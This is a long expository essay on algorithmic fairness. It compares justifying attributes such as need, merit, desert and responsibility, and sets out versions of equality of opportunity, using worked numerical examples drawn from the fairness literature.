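# What can justify unequal benefits in algorithmic decisions: equality of opportunity, need, merit, desert and responsibility

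## What it means for an attribute to justify unequal benefits

An algorithmic decision system uses a statistical model to decide, or help someone decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a school place, a welfare payment or a medical treatment. Such a system leaves some people better off than others, and often nobody objects. A hospital that treats the sick and sends the healthy home gives unequal benefits for a good reason. A bank that turns down women more often than men who would repay just as reliably seems to have no such reason. The cases differ in whether some attribute of the people concerned makes it just for one of them to expect more than another. Such an attribute is a justifying attribute (J), and disputes about the fairness of a decision system are very often about what J should be.

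Most of these systems share one structure, which Baumann (2025) describes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. The decision requires a fact that nobody can observe yet, the true outcome Y. A model trained on past cases therefore predicts Y from known features of the decision subject, the person about whom the system decides. A decision rule then turns the prediction into a decision D. The simplest rule gives a positive decision (D=1) to everyone whose predicted score is above a cut-off and a negative one (D=0) to everyone else. In the loan example of Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, D is whether the bank grants the loan and Y is whether the borrower repays it by the end of its term.

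Prediction errors can fall more heavily on some groups than on others, but even accurate predictions leave open the question of who should benefit more. Baumann recounts how Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers on their employment potential. It gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. Even if the scores had been perfectly accurate, a low score might be a reason to give someone less support if support should go to the people most likely to find work with it, but it would be a reason to give more if support should go to those who will struggle most without it.

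### Benefit, groups and justifying attribute

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, ask a system's designers to define three things before judging its fairness: the benefit it distributes, the groups to compare, and whatever justifies unequal benefits.

The benefit, U, is the gain or loss to the decision subject, as distinct from the profit or savings of whoever runs the system. A favourable decision is sometimes an adequate measure of U, but it can also leave the subject worse off. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new drug that cures a cancer but causes serious side effects in some patients. It scores a year free of both at 0, a year with the untreated cancer at −0.4, and a year with the side effects at −0.8. For a patient whose chance of escaping side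 effects is p, treatment has an expected value of −0.8 × (1 − p), which is better than −0.4 only if p is above one half. Counting treatments as benefits would record a gain for patients with p below one half, although the drug makes them worse off on average. U therefore often depends on both D and Y. Since Y is unknown at the time of the decision, fairness comparisons use expected benefit, the average over people of a given description.

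Membership in the groups, G, gives nobody a stronger or weaker claim. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, add that a group must be socially salient, meaning that perceived membership shapes how people deal with one another across many settings, as it does with race and sex. Having an odd-numbered birthday is just as arbitrary but doesn't shape social life in this way, so on their account a system that happens to favour people with odd birthdays is a matter of luck. Baumann and Heitz judge a rule by how the groups fare under it, whether or not the system uses group membership as an input.

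Two people with the same value of J, the attribute that justifies unequal benefits, have equally strong claims to the benefit. J can be a yes-or-no fact or a position on a scale. It can also be empty, if everyone's claim is equally strong.

Loi and colleagues use these three elements to state a principle they call fair equality of chances: people who are equal in the justifying attribute should have the same expected benefit, whatever their social group. In symbols,

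E(U | J=j, G=g) = E(U | J=j, G=g′) for every j, g and g′.

E(U | …) is the average benefit among people who fit the description after the bar. So we compare the groups' average benefits among people with the same value of J, and repeat this for each value. The equation does not limit how benefits differ between people with different values of J. A rule that gave everything to people with weak claims and nothing to people with strong ones would satisfy it, as long as it did so in every group. This is one reason to read the principle as Loi and colleagues do, as a necessary but not sufficient condition of a fair procedure.

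### The same decisions under three justifying attributes

Suppose a city runs a support programme for people in financial trouble. Y is whether a person is in high need, which the city can only estimate. Groups A and B have 100 people each, with 60 in high need in A and 30 in B. In both groups, the city's rule selects half of the people in high need and a tenth of the rest, so it selects 30 + 4 = 34 people from A and 15 + 7 = 22 from B. Assume a place is worth the same to everyone, so U is 1 for those who get one and 0 for those who do not. A group's expected benefit is then its selection rate.

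The rule is fair if need justifies unequal benefits, because the two groups' rates match both among people in high need and among everyone else. If nothing justifies a difference, the rule is unfair, because the groups' overall rates are 34% and 22%.

Let J be a long work record. Each group has 40 people with one, of whom 20 are in high need in A and 10 in B. Work record has no influence on selection beyond its link with need. Among people with a long record, the programme therefore takes 10 in high need and 2 others in A, which is 12 of 40 (30%), and 5 in high need and 3 others in B, which is 8 of 40 (20%). The rates also differ among people without a long record, at 22 of 60 in A and 14 of 60 in B, so the rule fails again.

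| Justifying attribute | People compared | Selected in A | Selected in B | Equal chances? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need | High need | 30 of 60 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | Yes |
| Need | Everyone else | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | Yes |
| None | Everyone | 34 of 100 (34%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | No |
| Long work record | Long record | 12 of 40 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | No |
| Long work record | No long record | 22 of 60 (37%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | No |

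The same 56 people get help in every row, and the choice of J alone settles the verdict.

The choice of J also determines what would count as a repair. Suppose the city decides that nothing justifies a difference and takes 28 people from each group, still accepting a tenth of those who are not in high need. It now reaches 24 of the 60 high-need people in A, or 40%, and 21 of the 30 in B, or 70%. Someone who thinks need justifies a difference will say the city has made a fair rule unfair. The conflict arises because high need is twice as common in A as in B. If the two groups had the same pattern of need and work record, the rule would pass under all three choices of J, and the city would not have to choose among them.

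### From accountability features to an open justifier

The idea of comparing only people who are alike in some morally relevant way reached this field through economics. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) borrows from economic models of equality of opportunity, which divide the causes of a person's position into circumstances, such as sex or family background, and effort. "Effort" here covers everything for which others may hold a person accountable. The paper likewise divides a dataset's features into accountability features, such as job-related education and experience, and arbitrary features, such as race, gender and possibly postcode. People with the same accountability features should then have the same prospect of gaining or losing from the system's errors. The paper measures these gains and losses against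 an "effort-based utility", the benefit a person would earn from those features alone.

"Accountability" is a tolerable name for what justifies choosing one job applicant over another, but it describes medical need badly. Nobody holds a child accountable for having leukaemia, yet the leukaemia justifies giving that child a hospital bed and sending a healthy child home.

Loi and Heidari, who had both worked on the earlier paper, dropped the restriction when they wrote with Herlitz. In their joint paper, the justifier can rest on need, responsibility or desert, and it can change from one context to another. They use "desert*" for anything that justifies inequality, which is easy to confuse with desert in the ordinary sense. Baumann and Heitz, who built on an earlier version of that work, point out that J plays the same formal role as the accountability features did, and that the change is moral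 because J may now stand for need, merit, responsibility or desert. They also added the case with no justifier. If the decision itself is the benefit, the principle then reduces to statistical parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions. Baumann and colleagues renamed J the "claim differentiator".

Wilms and Heitz use the equation as their general form of equality-based fairness, with J limited to three options: nothing, the true outcome Y, or the decision D. With suitable choices of U, the last two give the statistical tests known as separation and sufficiency. Y and D are convenient because a system's records often contain them, but neither is a moral reason for anything. If a borrower would have repaid a loan, for example, someone still has to argue that this fact strengthens the borrower's claim, and on what ground.

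### Just outcomes and fair procedures

The support programme passed the test with J set to need, yet it left 45 of the 90 people in high need without help. A distinction that the political philosopher John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) explains why the programme can still be called fair. He sorted procedures by how they relate to the right result.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. The right result is equal slices, and having whoever cuts the cake take the last piece achieves it. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It also has an independent standard, that the court should convict the guilty and only the guilty, but no set of rules can guarantee this, and a properly run trial will sometimes convict an innocent person. Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. No distribution of winnings is right in advance,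 and any distribution that results from a series of fair bets is fair because the bets were.

Decisions based on predictions are imperfect procedures, as trials are. They rely on a view of who ought to get the benefit, but only approximate it. Loi and colleagues therefore use "just" for outcomes and "fair" for procedures. An outcome is unjust when two people with equal claims get different results, and every imperfect procedure produces some unjust outcomes. The procedure becomes unfair when those outcomes tend to fall on one social group more than another.

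A rule can make outcomes more just without being fair, and vice versa. Suppose the city buys a better model and pays for more places. The new rule reaches 54 of the 60 high-need people in A (90%) and 24 of the 30 in B (80%), and still selects a tenth of everyone else. The number of high-need people who go without help drops from 45 to 12, while the number who get help without being in high need stays at 11. The outcomes are much more just, but the rule is now unfair because high-need people have a better chance of a place in A than in B. A lottery for places, as Loi and colleagues acknowledge, would satisfy fair equality of chances whatever J is, but it would mostly ignore who has a claim to a place.

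Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, draw much the same distinction in discussing measurement. They imagine students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives a B to everyone in one group and a C to everyone in a second, much smaller group. Because the second group is small, the overall spread of grades hardly changes, and an evaluator who looks only at individuals might conclude that equally deserving students got roughly equal grades. Only a comparison of the group averages reveals the bias. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that an evaluator needs to check both how far individuals are from what they should get and how those shortfalls divide between groups.

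Loi and colleagues appeal to cases to argue that the group pattern matters even if each individual injustice is the same size either way. They acknowledge that they offer no foundational argument. If courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent White men, or if a welfare office helps 80% of needy boys and 70% of needy girls, the gap seems unfair, at least until someone gives a countervailing reason. They think this judgement still holds when we learn that race or sex did not cause the gap, provided the link with the group is robust.

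The philosopher Beigang disagrees. He describes an algorithm that makes more errors about young people, and therefore about an ethnic group that happens to be younger. In his view, the algorithm has an age bias but is not unfair to the ethnic group. Loi and colleagues reply that it is unfair to the group, even though an age bias explains why. Both sides agree on the facts but dispute whether group inequality matters in itself or only as a sign of how a system treats individuals. Someone who takes the second view will find fair equality of chances too strict.

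Its requirement of equality is also open to question. The city could make its improved rule fair by cutting the rate in A from 90% to 80%, which would turn away six more people in high need and help nobody in B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Baumann and colleagues respond by making the pattern of distribution a separate choice, so one could, for instance, maximise the worst-off group's expected benefit instead of equalising expected benefits. Loi and colleagues also think a version like this is worth exploring. J is still needed under either pattern, because one must know whose claims are equal before asking which group among them is worst off.

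### Where the justifying attribute comes from

The equation takes J as an input, so it can't determine which attribute J should be. It can be calculated just as well for shoe size as for need or work record.

The maxim "treat like cases alike" doesn't settle which attributes can justify unequal benefits either, because people can follow it and still disagree about which likenesses matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry illustrates this with COMPAS, a tool that courts in several US states use to predict reoffending. Critics compared defendants who did not reoffend, and found that the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than White defendants. Its defenders compared defendants with the same score, and found that Black and White defendants reoffended at the same rate.

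The choice of J has to be justified independently of the results. If one could choose whatever attribute makes the groups come out equal, the test would be meaningless. For example, if the benefit is the decision itself, one could set J to the decision as well. Everyone with D=1 would then have a benefit of 1 and everyone with D=0 a benefit of 0, in every group, however biased the rule. Baumann and Heitz rule this out by requiring J, G and U to differ from one another. But an organisation that is allowed to choose J after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding one that makes its rule pass.

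Loi and colleagues start with a view about just outcomes and derive U and J from it. In their example, a city gives out cash to keep children in school. They assume for the sake of argument that an ideally just distribution would give the cash to all and only the children who would otherwise leave school early. U is then the cash, and J is whether the child leaves school. If they had assumed that the cash should go to the poorest families, J would have been family income. School records cannot show which assumption is right, but they can make either one harder to apply. For example, if the cash works, the records will show that some children stayed who would have left without it.

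Even a routine choice of J involves substantial moral assumptions. Baumann and colleagues identify three that a bank makes if it checks only that men and women who would repay have the same chance of a loan: that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who repay have a claim, and that the bank can ignore what happens to people who default. They think each is open to reasonable dispute.

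Such claims are the subject of theories of distributive justice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* (2003) entry describes as principles for allocating goods that are in short supply relative to demand. Computer scientists have mostly left the choice to others. Heidari and colleagues put it outside the scope of their paper and refer it to domain experts and stakeholders, noting economist John Roemer's proposal that societies decide it democratically. By contrast, the method in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) has an answer built in. It tries to predict the decision a person deserves in view of their "actions, efforts, or abilities" and counts every departure from that decision as unfairness. This list groups things that philosophers tend to keep separate, since a person can have great ability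 without having used it.

Four grounds, or moral reasons for giving some people more than others, come up often, and each would suggest a different J for the city's support programme.

Need is what a person lacks and would be harmed by going without. *To Have a Need* (Colton 2023) analyses it as a way in which the expected quality of a person's life depends on having the thing. Here J would be how badly off an applicant would be without the programme. Merit consists of the qualities that enable a person to do well in a position or task. If the programme were a training course, J might be the likelihood of completing it. Desert is what a person is owed because of something about them, usually something they have done. A city that saw its support as a return for past contributions could naturally use a long work record as J. Responsibility is the degree to which a person's situation results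 from choices they can fairly be held to. A city that relied on it would want to know whether an applicant's debts came from a gambling habit or a factory closure.

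## Equality of opportunity: which attributes must not count

People who disagree about whether need or merit should decide who gets a place may still agree that race should not. Equality of opportunity builds on this kind of agreement. It divides everything that affects a person's prospects into circumstances, which should make no difference, and other factors, which may. This makes it less a justification for unequal benefits than a framework that allows for several justifications. Its supporters disagree about which factors count as circumstances, and the framework can't resolve that disagreement.

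Computer scientists have borrowed Roemer's version of equality of opportunity, which lets each society decide which factors count as circumstances. In an essay for Boston Review, he expects the United States to count fewer than Sweden. He illustrates the general idea with a parent of three. While the children are young, the parent spends more on the one who is slow to learn, because otherwise that child would have a worse chance of a successful life. Once they have grown up with equal opportunities, one wants to teach music, another to climb Everest and the third to become a concert violinist. The parent can now divide the estate equally, even though the climber and the violinist need far more money to succeed. Equal outcomes would require giving each of those two a large share and the music teacher a small one.

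### Three versions of the doctrine

The least demanding version is formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents". Anyone may compete for a position, and the decision-maker considers only attributes relevant to doing the job well. A hiring system may therefore require a degree even if prejudice has kept many women out of university, as long as men need the same degree. Heidari and colleagues equate this version with removing sensitive attributes such as race and gender from the data.

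Removing these attributes often achieves little. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes a "gender-blind" algorithm that inferred gender from other features and marked down applicants it classed as women, including men with long hair. People also infer what they aren't told. Field studies found that when US employers could no longer ask about criminal records on application forms, they guessed from applicants' group membership. This hurt young Black men without a record and helped White applicants with one.

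A contest can also go wrong because its test is inaccurate. Scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, overstate how well students will do at college if they can afford a lot of preparation, and understate it if they can't. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's "formal-plus" version of equality of opportunity gives bonus points to groups whose later performance a test underestimates. The points are meant to make the prediction more accurate, not to compensate anyone for a bad start in life.

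The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that opens its warrior class to everyone by competition. The children of warriors still win because their food and training have made them the best fighters, as an accurate test would confirm. This society satisfies formal equality of opportunity but not Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects wherever in society they start. Under Rawls's principle, class and upbringing are circumstances, but native talent is not. Rawls did not think that people deserve their talents, but he addressed that problem through a separate rule, the difference principle, which allows social inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible.

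Luck egalitarians think talent must not count either, because people don't choose to be born gifted, just as they don't choose to be born rich. In their view, only what people are responsible for may affect how they fare. The table shows what each version of equality of opportunity would let a university's admissions system use.

| Version | What may affect prospects | What must not | What an admissions system may use |
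| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | Relevant qualifications, however acquired | Race, sex and anything else irrelevant to the position | Test scores at face value |
| Rawls's | Native talent and willingness to use it | Also class, family and schooling | Scores adjusted for upbringing |
| Luck egalitarian | Choices a person is responsible for | Also native talent | Scores adjusted for upbringing and talent |

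Heidari and colleagues also list a libertarian version of equality of opportunity, which would let a firm use any information it lawfully holds, including race. Arif Khan and colleagues deny that this is equality of opportunity, because libertarians regard no attribute of a person as arbitrary and so exclude none.

### Equal effort or equal rank

Economists have turned the two more demanding versions into formulas. They write c for a person's circumstances, e for effort in the broad sense that covers all accountability features, and φ for the policy in force. Following the economists Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, Heidari and colleagues define Rawlsian equality of opportunity as

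F^φ(· | c, e) = F^φ(· | c′, e) for every c, c′ and e.

F gives, for each amount of benefit, the share of people who get that amount or less. The formula requires people who make the same effort to face the same distribution of benefits, whatever their circumstances. This is stricter than fair equality of chances, which compares only averages. If everyone in one group gets 50, while half of another group gets 0 and the other half 100, the two groups have the same average but different distributions. The two requirements are equivalent when the benefit is simply getting a place or not.

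The Rawlsian formula measures effort in absolute terms, so five years of education count the same for everyone. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, thinks this holds people responsible for too much, because circumstances also shape how much effort people make. He groups people with the same circumstances into a "type" and measures a person's effort by rank within that type. Suppose that efforts are spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer concludes that a disadvantaged person who makes this effort tried very hard and an advantaged person who makes it did not.

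With π for a person's rank in their type, from 0 to 1, the luck egalitarian definition becomes

F^φ(· | c, π) = F^φ(· | c′, π) for every c, c′ and π.

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating gender as a circumstance and years of education as effort. Alice and Bob have 5 years each, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. The Rawlsian definition requires Alice and Bob to have the same prospects. It requires nothing for Anna or Ben, since no applicant of the other gender has the same education. The luck egalitarian definition compares applicants by their education rank within their own gender. Alice and Ben both rank first, so they should have the same prospects, and so should Anna and Bob, who both rank second. If higher-ranked applicants get better jobs, Alice will get a better job than Bob even though they have the same education.

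In Roemer's best-known example, a society has to decide how much of the cost of treating lung cancer it will pay for people who smoked. It lists the circumstances that influence smoking, such as age, ethnicity, gender and occupation, and sorts people into types by them. In the Boston Review essay, the median 60-year-old White female college professor has smoked for 8 years, and the median 60-year-old Black male steelworker for 30. Half of each type smoked less than its median member did, so Roemer regards these two people as having acted with comparable responsibility. If society pays all the medical costs of the median professor who gets lung cancer, it should do the same for the median steelworker. It should also treat a professor and a steelworker alike if both are at the 80th percentile of their types, although it may pay less for them than for people at the median. Society will spend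 more on the steelworkers overall, because 30 years of smoking causes far more cancer than 8.

The example also shows how the list of circumstances can grow. Roemer mentions then-recent news that cigarette makers had been adding nicotine to tobacco to make it more addictive. If doctors could measure how prone each person is to addiction, he would add that to the list, and some of what had looked like weak will would be attributed to biology.

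### Objections to ranking

The method attributes to effort anything the list of circumstances leaves out. If types reflect only parents' social status, the high wages a gifted child later earns will look like the result of effort. Roemer calls this assumption politically conservative because it credits too much to effort, which leads to policies that compensate disadvantaged people too little.

Adding circumstances to the list is the obvious remedy, but each addition makes the types smaller. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, uses an example with five circumstances: family income, sex, race, rural or urban background, and IQ. With four levels each for income and IQ and two for each of the others, there are 128 types. A population of about a million would have roughly 8,000 people per type, which is plenty. A lender with 500 applicants would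 have about four per type, too few for ranking first to mean much. Roemer says that Sweden's registry of residents can support more than a thousand types, but that hardly any other country has comparable data. Elsewhere, researchers can only find a lower bound on how much inequality is due to circumstances.

A sufficiently complete list of circumstances would put every person in a type of their own and leave no differences to attribute to effort. Roemer resists going that far, and recalls opposing a collaborator who wanted to count brain scans as circumstances. He argues that every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for it, so finding that state excuses nobody without a theory of what caused the action. Some philosophers invent cases in which a missing circumstance makes the method give the wrong answer. Roemer replies that social scientists aim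 to get things approximately right. This is a good reply when the policy is a school budget or a tax schedule, but it is weaker when a system decides about one applicant at a time, because an applicant whom the list misdescribes bears the whole error.

A different objection is that rank doesn't measure effort. Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, argues that neither Roemer's comparisons within types nor those between them capture responsible action. Roemer concedes that the comparison within types does not separate effort from luck. In practice he does not observe effort but assumes that more effort brings a better result, so someone at the 60th percentile of income for their type counts as being at the 60th percentile of effort. A person who worked hard and was unlucky will therefore appear lazy. Roemer responds by measuring more circumstances, which brings back the problem of small types.

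On comparisons between types, he argues that nobody is responsible for their type, so nobody can be responsible for how much its members typically smoke or study. Once society has listed everything beyond people's control, any remaining difference within a type is a matter of choice "by definition". But any errors in that list carry over into the ranking.

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels object that judging how responsibly people have behaved requires intrusive and demeaning questions. Roemer answers that a policy can compensate for circumstances without asking individuals about them. In his example, rich people get cancer, while poor people get both cancer and tuberculosis. A health ministry can give the same treatment to everyone with a given disease and still raise the life expectancy of the poor by spending more on tuberculosis. If it needs information about people's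 habits, it can study a small random sample. This approach may rule out policies that would narrow the gap further, but Roemer thinks protecting patients' privacy and trust can justify that. An admissions system that ranks applicants within types does need information about individuals, because it must assign each applicant to a type.

### Effort-based utility and a simulation

Heidari and colleagues apply both definitions to predictive models by treating the model as the policy. A person's effort-based utility, d, is what they would get if only their accountability features counted, such as the salary that fits an employee's education and experience. Subtracting it from the utility they actually get, a, gives their advantage:

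u = a − d.

An employee whose record warrants a salary of 50,000 gains 5,000 if the model sets it at 55,000 and loses 5,000 if the model sets it at 45,000. A model that gave everyone what their record warranted would create no such gains or losses. Real models make errors, and equality of opportunity then requires that people's chances of gaining or losing from them not depend on their circumstances. Nobody can directly observe what a record warrants, so someone has to decide how to estimate it from the data, and that decision contains the moral judgement about what people are owed.

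Subtracting d changes the verdict under the luck egalitarian definition but not under the Rawlsian one, where the people being compared all have the same d. Suppose Alice's education warrants a salary of 50,000 and Ben's warrants 70,000. They have the same rank, so their values of u should be equal, which means Ben should be paid 20,000 more than Alice. This conflicts with the reason for ranking them equally, which was to give them the same prospects.

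A policy can also rarely equalise benefits at every rank at once. Roemer's usual compromise is to take the worse-off type's benefit at each rank and maximise the average of those benefits. Heidari and colleagues use a variant that Roemer also allows and that is easier to compute. It averages benefits over all ranks within each type and then maximises the lower average.

The two can rank policies differently. Suppose a policy gives 10 to the higher-ranked half of group A, nothing to the lower-ranked half, and 5 to everyone in group B. Both groups average 5, so the policy scores 5 under the variant. Roemer's usual formula takes the lower figure at each rank, 5 for the higher half and 0 for the lower, and averages them to get 2.5. A policy that gave everyone 4 would score 4 under both, so it would rank higher under Roemer's formula but lower under the variant. The variant is simpler because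 it doesn't compare people of equal rank, but making that comparison was the purpose of Roemer's method.

Heidari and colleagues tried out their variant on the Crime and Communities data set, which describes 1,994 US neighbourhoods by 101 features. They trained a linear model to predict violent crime on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values for safer neighbourhoods. With y as the actual value and ŷ as the prediction, they assigned utilities as follows:

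- mostly White neighbourhoods: u = (1 + 0.5ŷy) − 0.5ŷ
- mostly non-White neighbourhoods: u = (1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ) − y

The term after the minus sign is the effort-based utility. Heidari and colleagues invented these functions for illustration and say the functions are not based on deep knowledge of how crime and policing affect residents.

Heidari and colleagues compared two ways of training the model. The first maximised the lower of the two groups' average utilities while keeping the prediction error under a cap. The second was an existing fairness method that controls the total of the errors. The existing method quickly closed the gaps between the groups in over-prediction and under-prediction, but left the worse-off group with a very low average utility. With the first method, raising the cap increased the worse-off group's utility and widened the gaps in errors. They conclude that using a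 fairness measure whose moral assumptions don't hold can have "devastating" consequences for a disadvantaged group.

The result depends heavily on the invented functions. "Disadvantaged" here means whichever group has the lower average utility, which may not be the group a reader would expect. A neighbourhood with a correctly predicted y = 0.5 has a utility of 2.25 if it is mostly non-White and 0.875 if it is mostly White. If all predictions were accurate, every mostly non-White neighbourhood would be at least as well off as every mostly White one. The simulation illustrates that equalising errors can conflict with raising the lowest average utility, but it is not evidence about who would lose from crime prediction in real neighbourhoods.

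### When injustice shapes the justifying attribute

Dividing attributes into circumstances, which must not count, and attributes that may count works well only if the circumstances don't influence the other attributes, and they often do. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) distinguish three things that a hiring system can easily conflate: the potential people are born with, the abilities they have by the time they apply, and the evidence of those abilities in a CV or test. They call whatever causes abilities to differ from potential "life's bias", and whatever distorts the evidence "measurement bias".

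They take a lending example from Reuben Binns, who also writes on algorithmic fairness. Suppose that credit records show women repaying loans less often than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, in which case the records understate how reliable women are. Or more women may be single parents and actually find it harder to repay. Better data would correct the first problem but not the second.

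Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants for sales jobs, with the same potential on average. Few people in group B could afford unpaid internships, so only 20 people in B have become good at selling, compared with 40 in group A. A firm hires half of the good salespeople in each group, 20 from A and 10 from B. This is fair if present ability is the attribute that justifies hiring someone, but unfair if potential is, because equally promising groups have hiring rates of 20% and 10%. Hiring 15 good salespeople from each group would equalise those rates, but a good salesperson would then have a 75% chance of being hired in B and a 37.5% chance in A.

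Hertweck and colleagues consider a natural rule for such cases: a system should select groups at equal rates if and only if they have equal potential and the difference between them comes from measurement bias or unjust life's bias. The rule includes only unjust life's bias because some life's bias seems acceptable. For example, a health service might spend more on screening one population for a hereditary disease that is common in it, which would reduce a disadvantage nobody chose. Some philosophers also think that parents who read bedtime stories do no injustice to other people's children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives their children an advantage. A strict luck egalitarian would disagree. So applying the rule requires a theory of justice, although Hertweck and colleagues point out that many inequalities in the United States today would be unjust under both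 Rawls's theory and luck egalitarianism.

They then use two invented cases to reject the rule. In the first, a painful congenital disorder is more common in one group because discrimination has forced pregnant women in that group to live near polluting factories. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes recurring migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows which fetuses need it. The disadvantaged group therefore receives treatment at a higher rate, and the cause of that difference is plainly unjust. But equalising the rates would mean either leaving someone with the disorder untreated or giving someone without it migraines for no reason. Nobody could prefer that for themselves, so nobody has a complaint against the unequal rates.

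Here, unlike in the sales jobs, need justifies the unequal benefits, so an injustice that makes people sicker also strengthens their claim, and a system that follows need directs more help to them. When ability is the justification, an injustice that leaves people less able weakens their claim, and a system that follows ability adds to their loss. An unjust origin is therefore a much more serious problem for some choices of J than for others.

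In the second case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other in the suburbs, and no injustice caused this. Sending the drones where they will save the most lives makes city residents, say, ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the chances should be more equal even though there is no injustice to correct. They admit that this example is less robust than the first, because someone who thinks that only the number of lives saved matters will reject it. Hertweck and colleagues would treat that number as a separate consideration and accept a compromise between it and equal chances.

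Arif Khan and colleagues make a broader criticism of judging decisions one at a time. They distinguish fair contests, which the best-qualified competitor wins, from fair life chances, where success over a lifetime does not depend on arbitrary factors. A series of fair contests can leave life chances very unfair. Before a contest, privileged people can turn their advantages into qualifications. Afterwards, the winners gain training and experience that help them win the next contest.

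In Arif Khan and colleagues' admissions example, group A has much lower test scores than group B because of its circumstances, though the two groups are equally talented. A formal approach sets one cut-off for everyone and admits almost nobody from A. Formal-plus sets a lower cut-off for A, on the assumption that the test underestimates how well its members will do. A luck egalitarian who follows Roemer gives the same decision to applicants at the 80th percentile of each group. On their reading, Rawls would have the university admit both applicants and also give the one from A tutoring or a scholarship, because otherwise that student will have to work much harder to do equally well.

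They argue that Heidari and colleagues reduce Rawls's principle to a test of single decisions, when he meant it to govern institutions over whole lives. They also deny that the principle takes effort at face value, so on their view the first of the two formal definitions is misnamed. The formula can still be a useful test under another name, but a model that passes it does not by itself give anyone fair life chances. A system that only accepts or rejects people cannot provide scholarships or tutoring.

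Arif Khan and colleagues hold that equality of opportunity applies only where people receive goods on the basis of qualifications. That would exclude most medical decisions, though Roemer's example of smokers suggests that the principle can apply more widely.

In recent work, Roemer thinks that where to correct for disadvantage depends on how directly a position serves the public. Spending on early education should aim only at equalising what children achieve. Medical schools should consider both opportunity and merit when admitting students. The exam that licenses surgeons should test merit alone, since patients will immediately depend on those who pass. If admitting more disadvantaged students to medical school made surgery worse, he would conclude that the correction should start at a younger age.

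He also holds that children below an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, are not responsible for what they do, so everything in their lives up to that age counts as circumstance. A system that allocates school places to 11-year-olds could then not count anything in their records as effort, however hard some of them had worked.

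## Need as the ground

A need differs from a want because leaving it unmet causes harm. A diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it, while someone who longs for a sports car will come to no harm without one. The philosopher David Wiggins built his account of need on this difference. Unlike wants, needs depend on people's bodies and surroundings rather than on what is in their minds. Wiggins set aside needs that exist only because of some further aim, as when a burglar needs a ladder. In the sense that matters morally, a person needs something if they will suffer harm without it, however things might realistically and acceptably turn out. Such needs vary in how grave and urgent they are, and in how easily a substitute can meet them.

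This leaves open what counts as harm. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) summarise two answers in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*. The philosopher Gillian Brock defines basic needs as whatever is indispensable for human functioning. Len Doyal and Ian Gough, who work on social policy, name two basic needs: physical health and autonomy, meaning the ability to deliberate and make decisions. They also list what people require to meet these needs, including nutritious food, protective housing, healthcare, economic security and close relationships. Unlike happiness, most of these can be checked by an agency from the outside.

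The reason to help someone in need is the harm that help would prevent. That harm is just as great for a reckless person as for a careful one, so a claim based on need doesn't depend on conduct. Anyone who thinks conduct should matter needs another ground for it. Kuppler and colleagues base claims of need on the moral equality of human beings, which they take to imply that everyone should be able to lead a recognisably human life. This argument supports giving people enough for such a life, but it gives no basis for choosing whom to help first when there isn't enough for everyone.

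### Who has the greater need?

Suppose a city has one place left in a programme for people at risk of homelessness. X's probability of being homeless next year is 0.9 without help and 0.8 with it. Y's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. X is at greater risk, but the programme would reduce Y's risk by four times as much.

Need can mean falling below a threshold. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that inequality among people who have enough is not important in itself. On this view, called sufficientarianism, the city would have to decide what risk of homelessness is too high. Only X has a claim if the threshold is 0.7, but both do if it is 0.4, and the city then needs another rule to choose between them.

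The further rule could be to help whoever is furthest from having enough, which favours X, or to maximise the number of people who have enough, which favours Y. Frankfurt gave an example that supports the second rule. Ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and there are forty units. Sharing them equally would kill everyone, while eight could live if two got nothing. Shortages like this are normal in housing. Kimura (2026) reports in *Report Details Severe Shortage of Housing for People Experiencing Homelessness* that US response systems had enough permanent housing in 2025 for 9% of people who were homeless.

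Derek Parfit's priority view holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, with no threshold at which this priority stops. Parfit stressed that the priority depends on how badly off a person is, not on how they compare with others. He likened the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe than people lower down but would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them.

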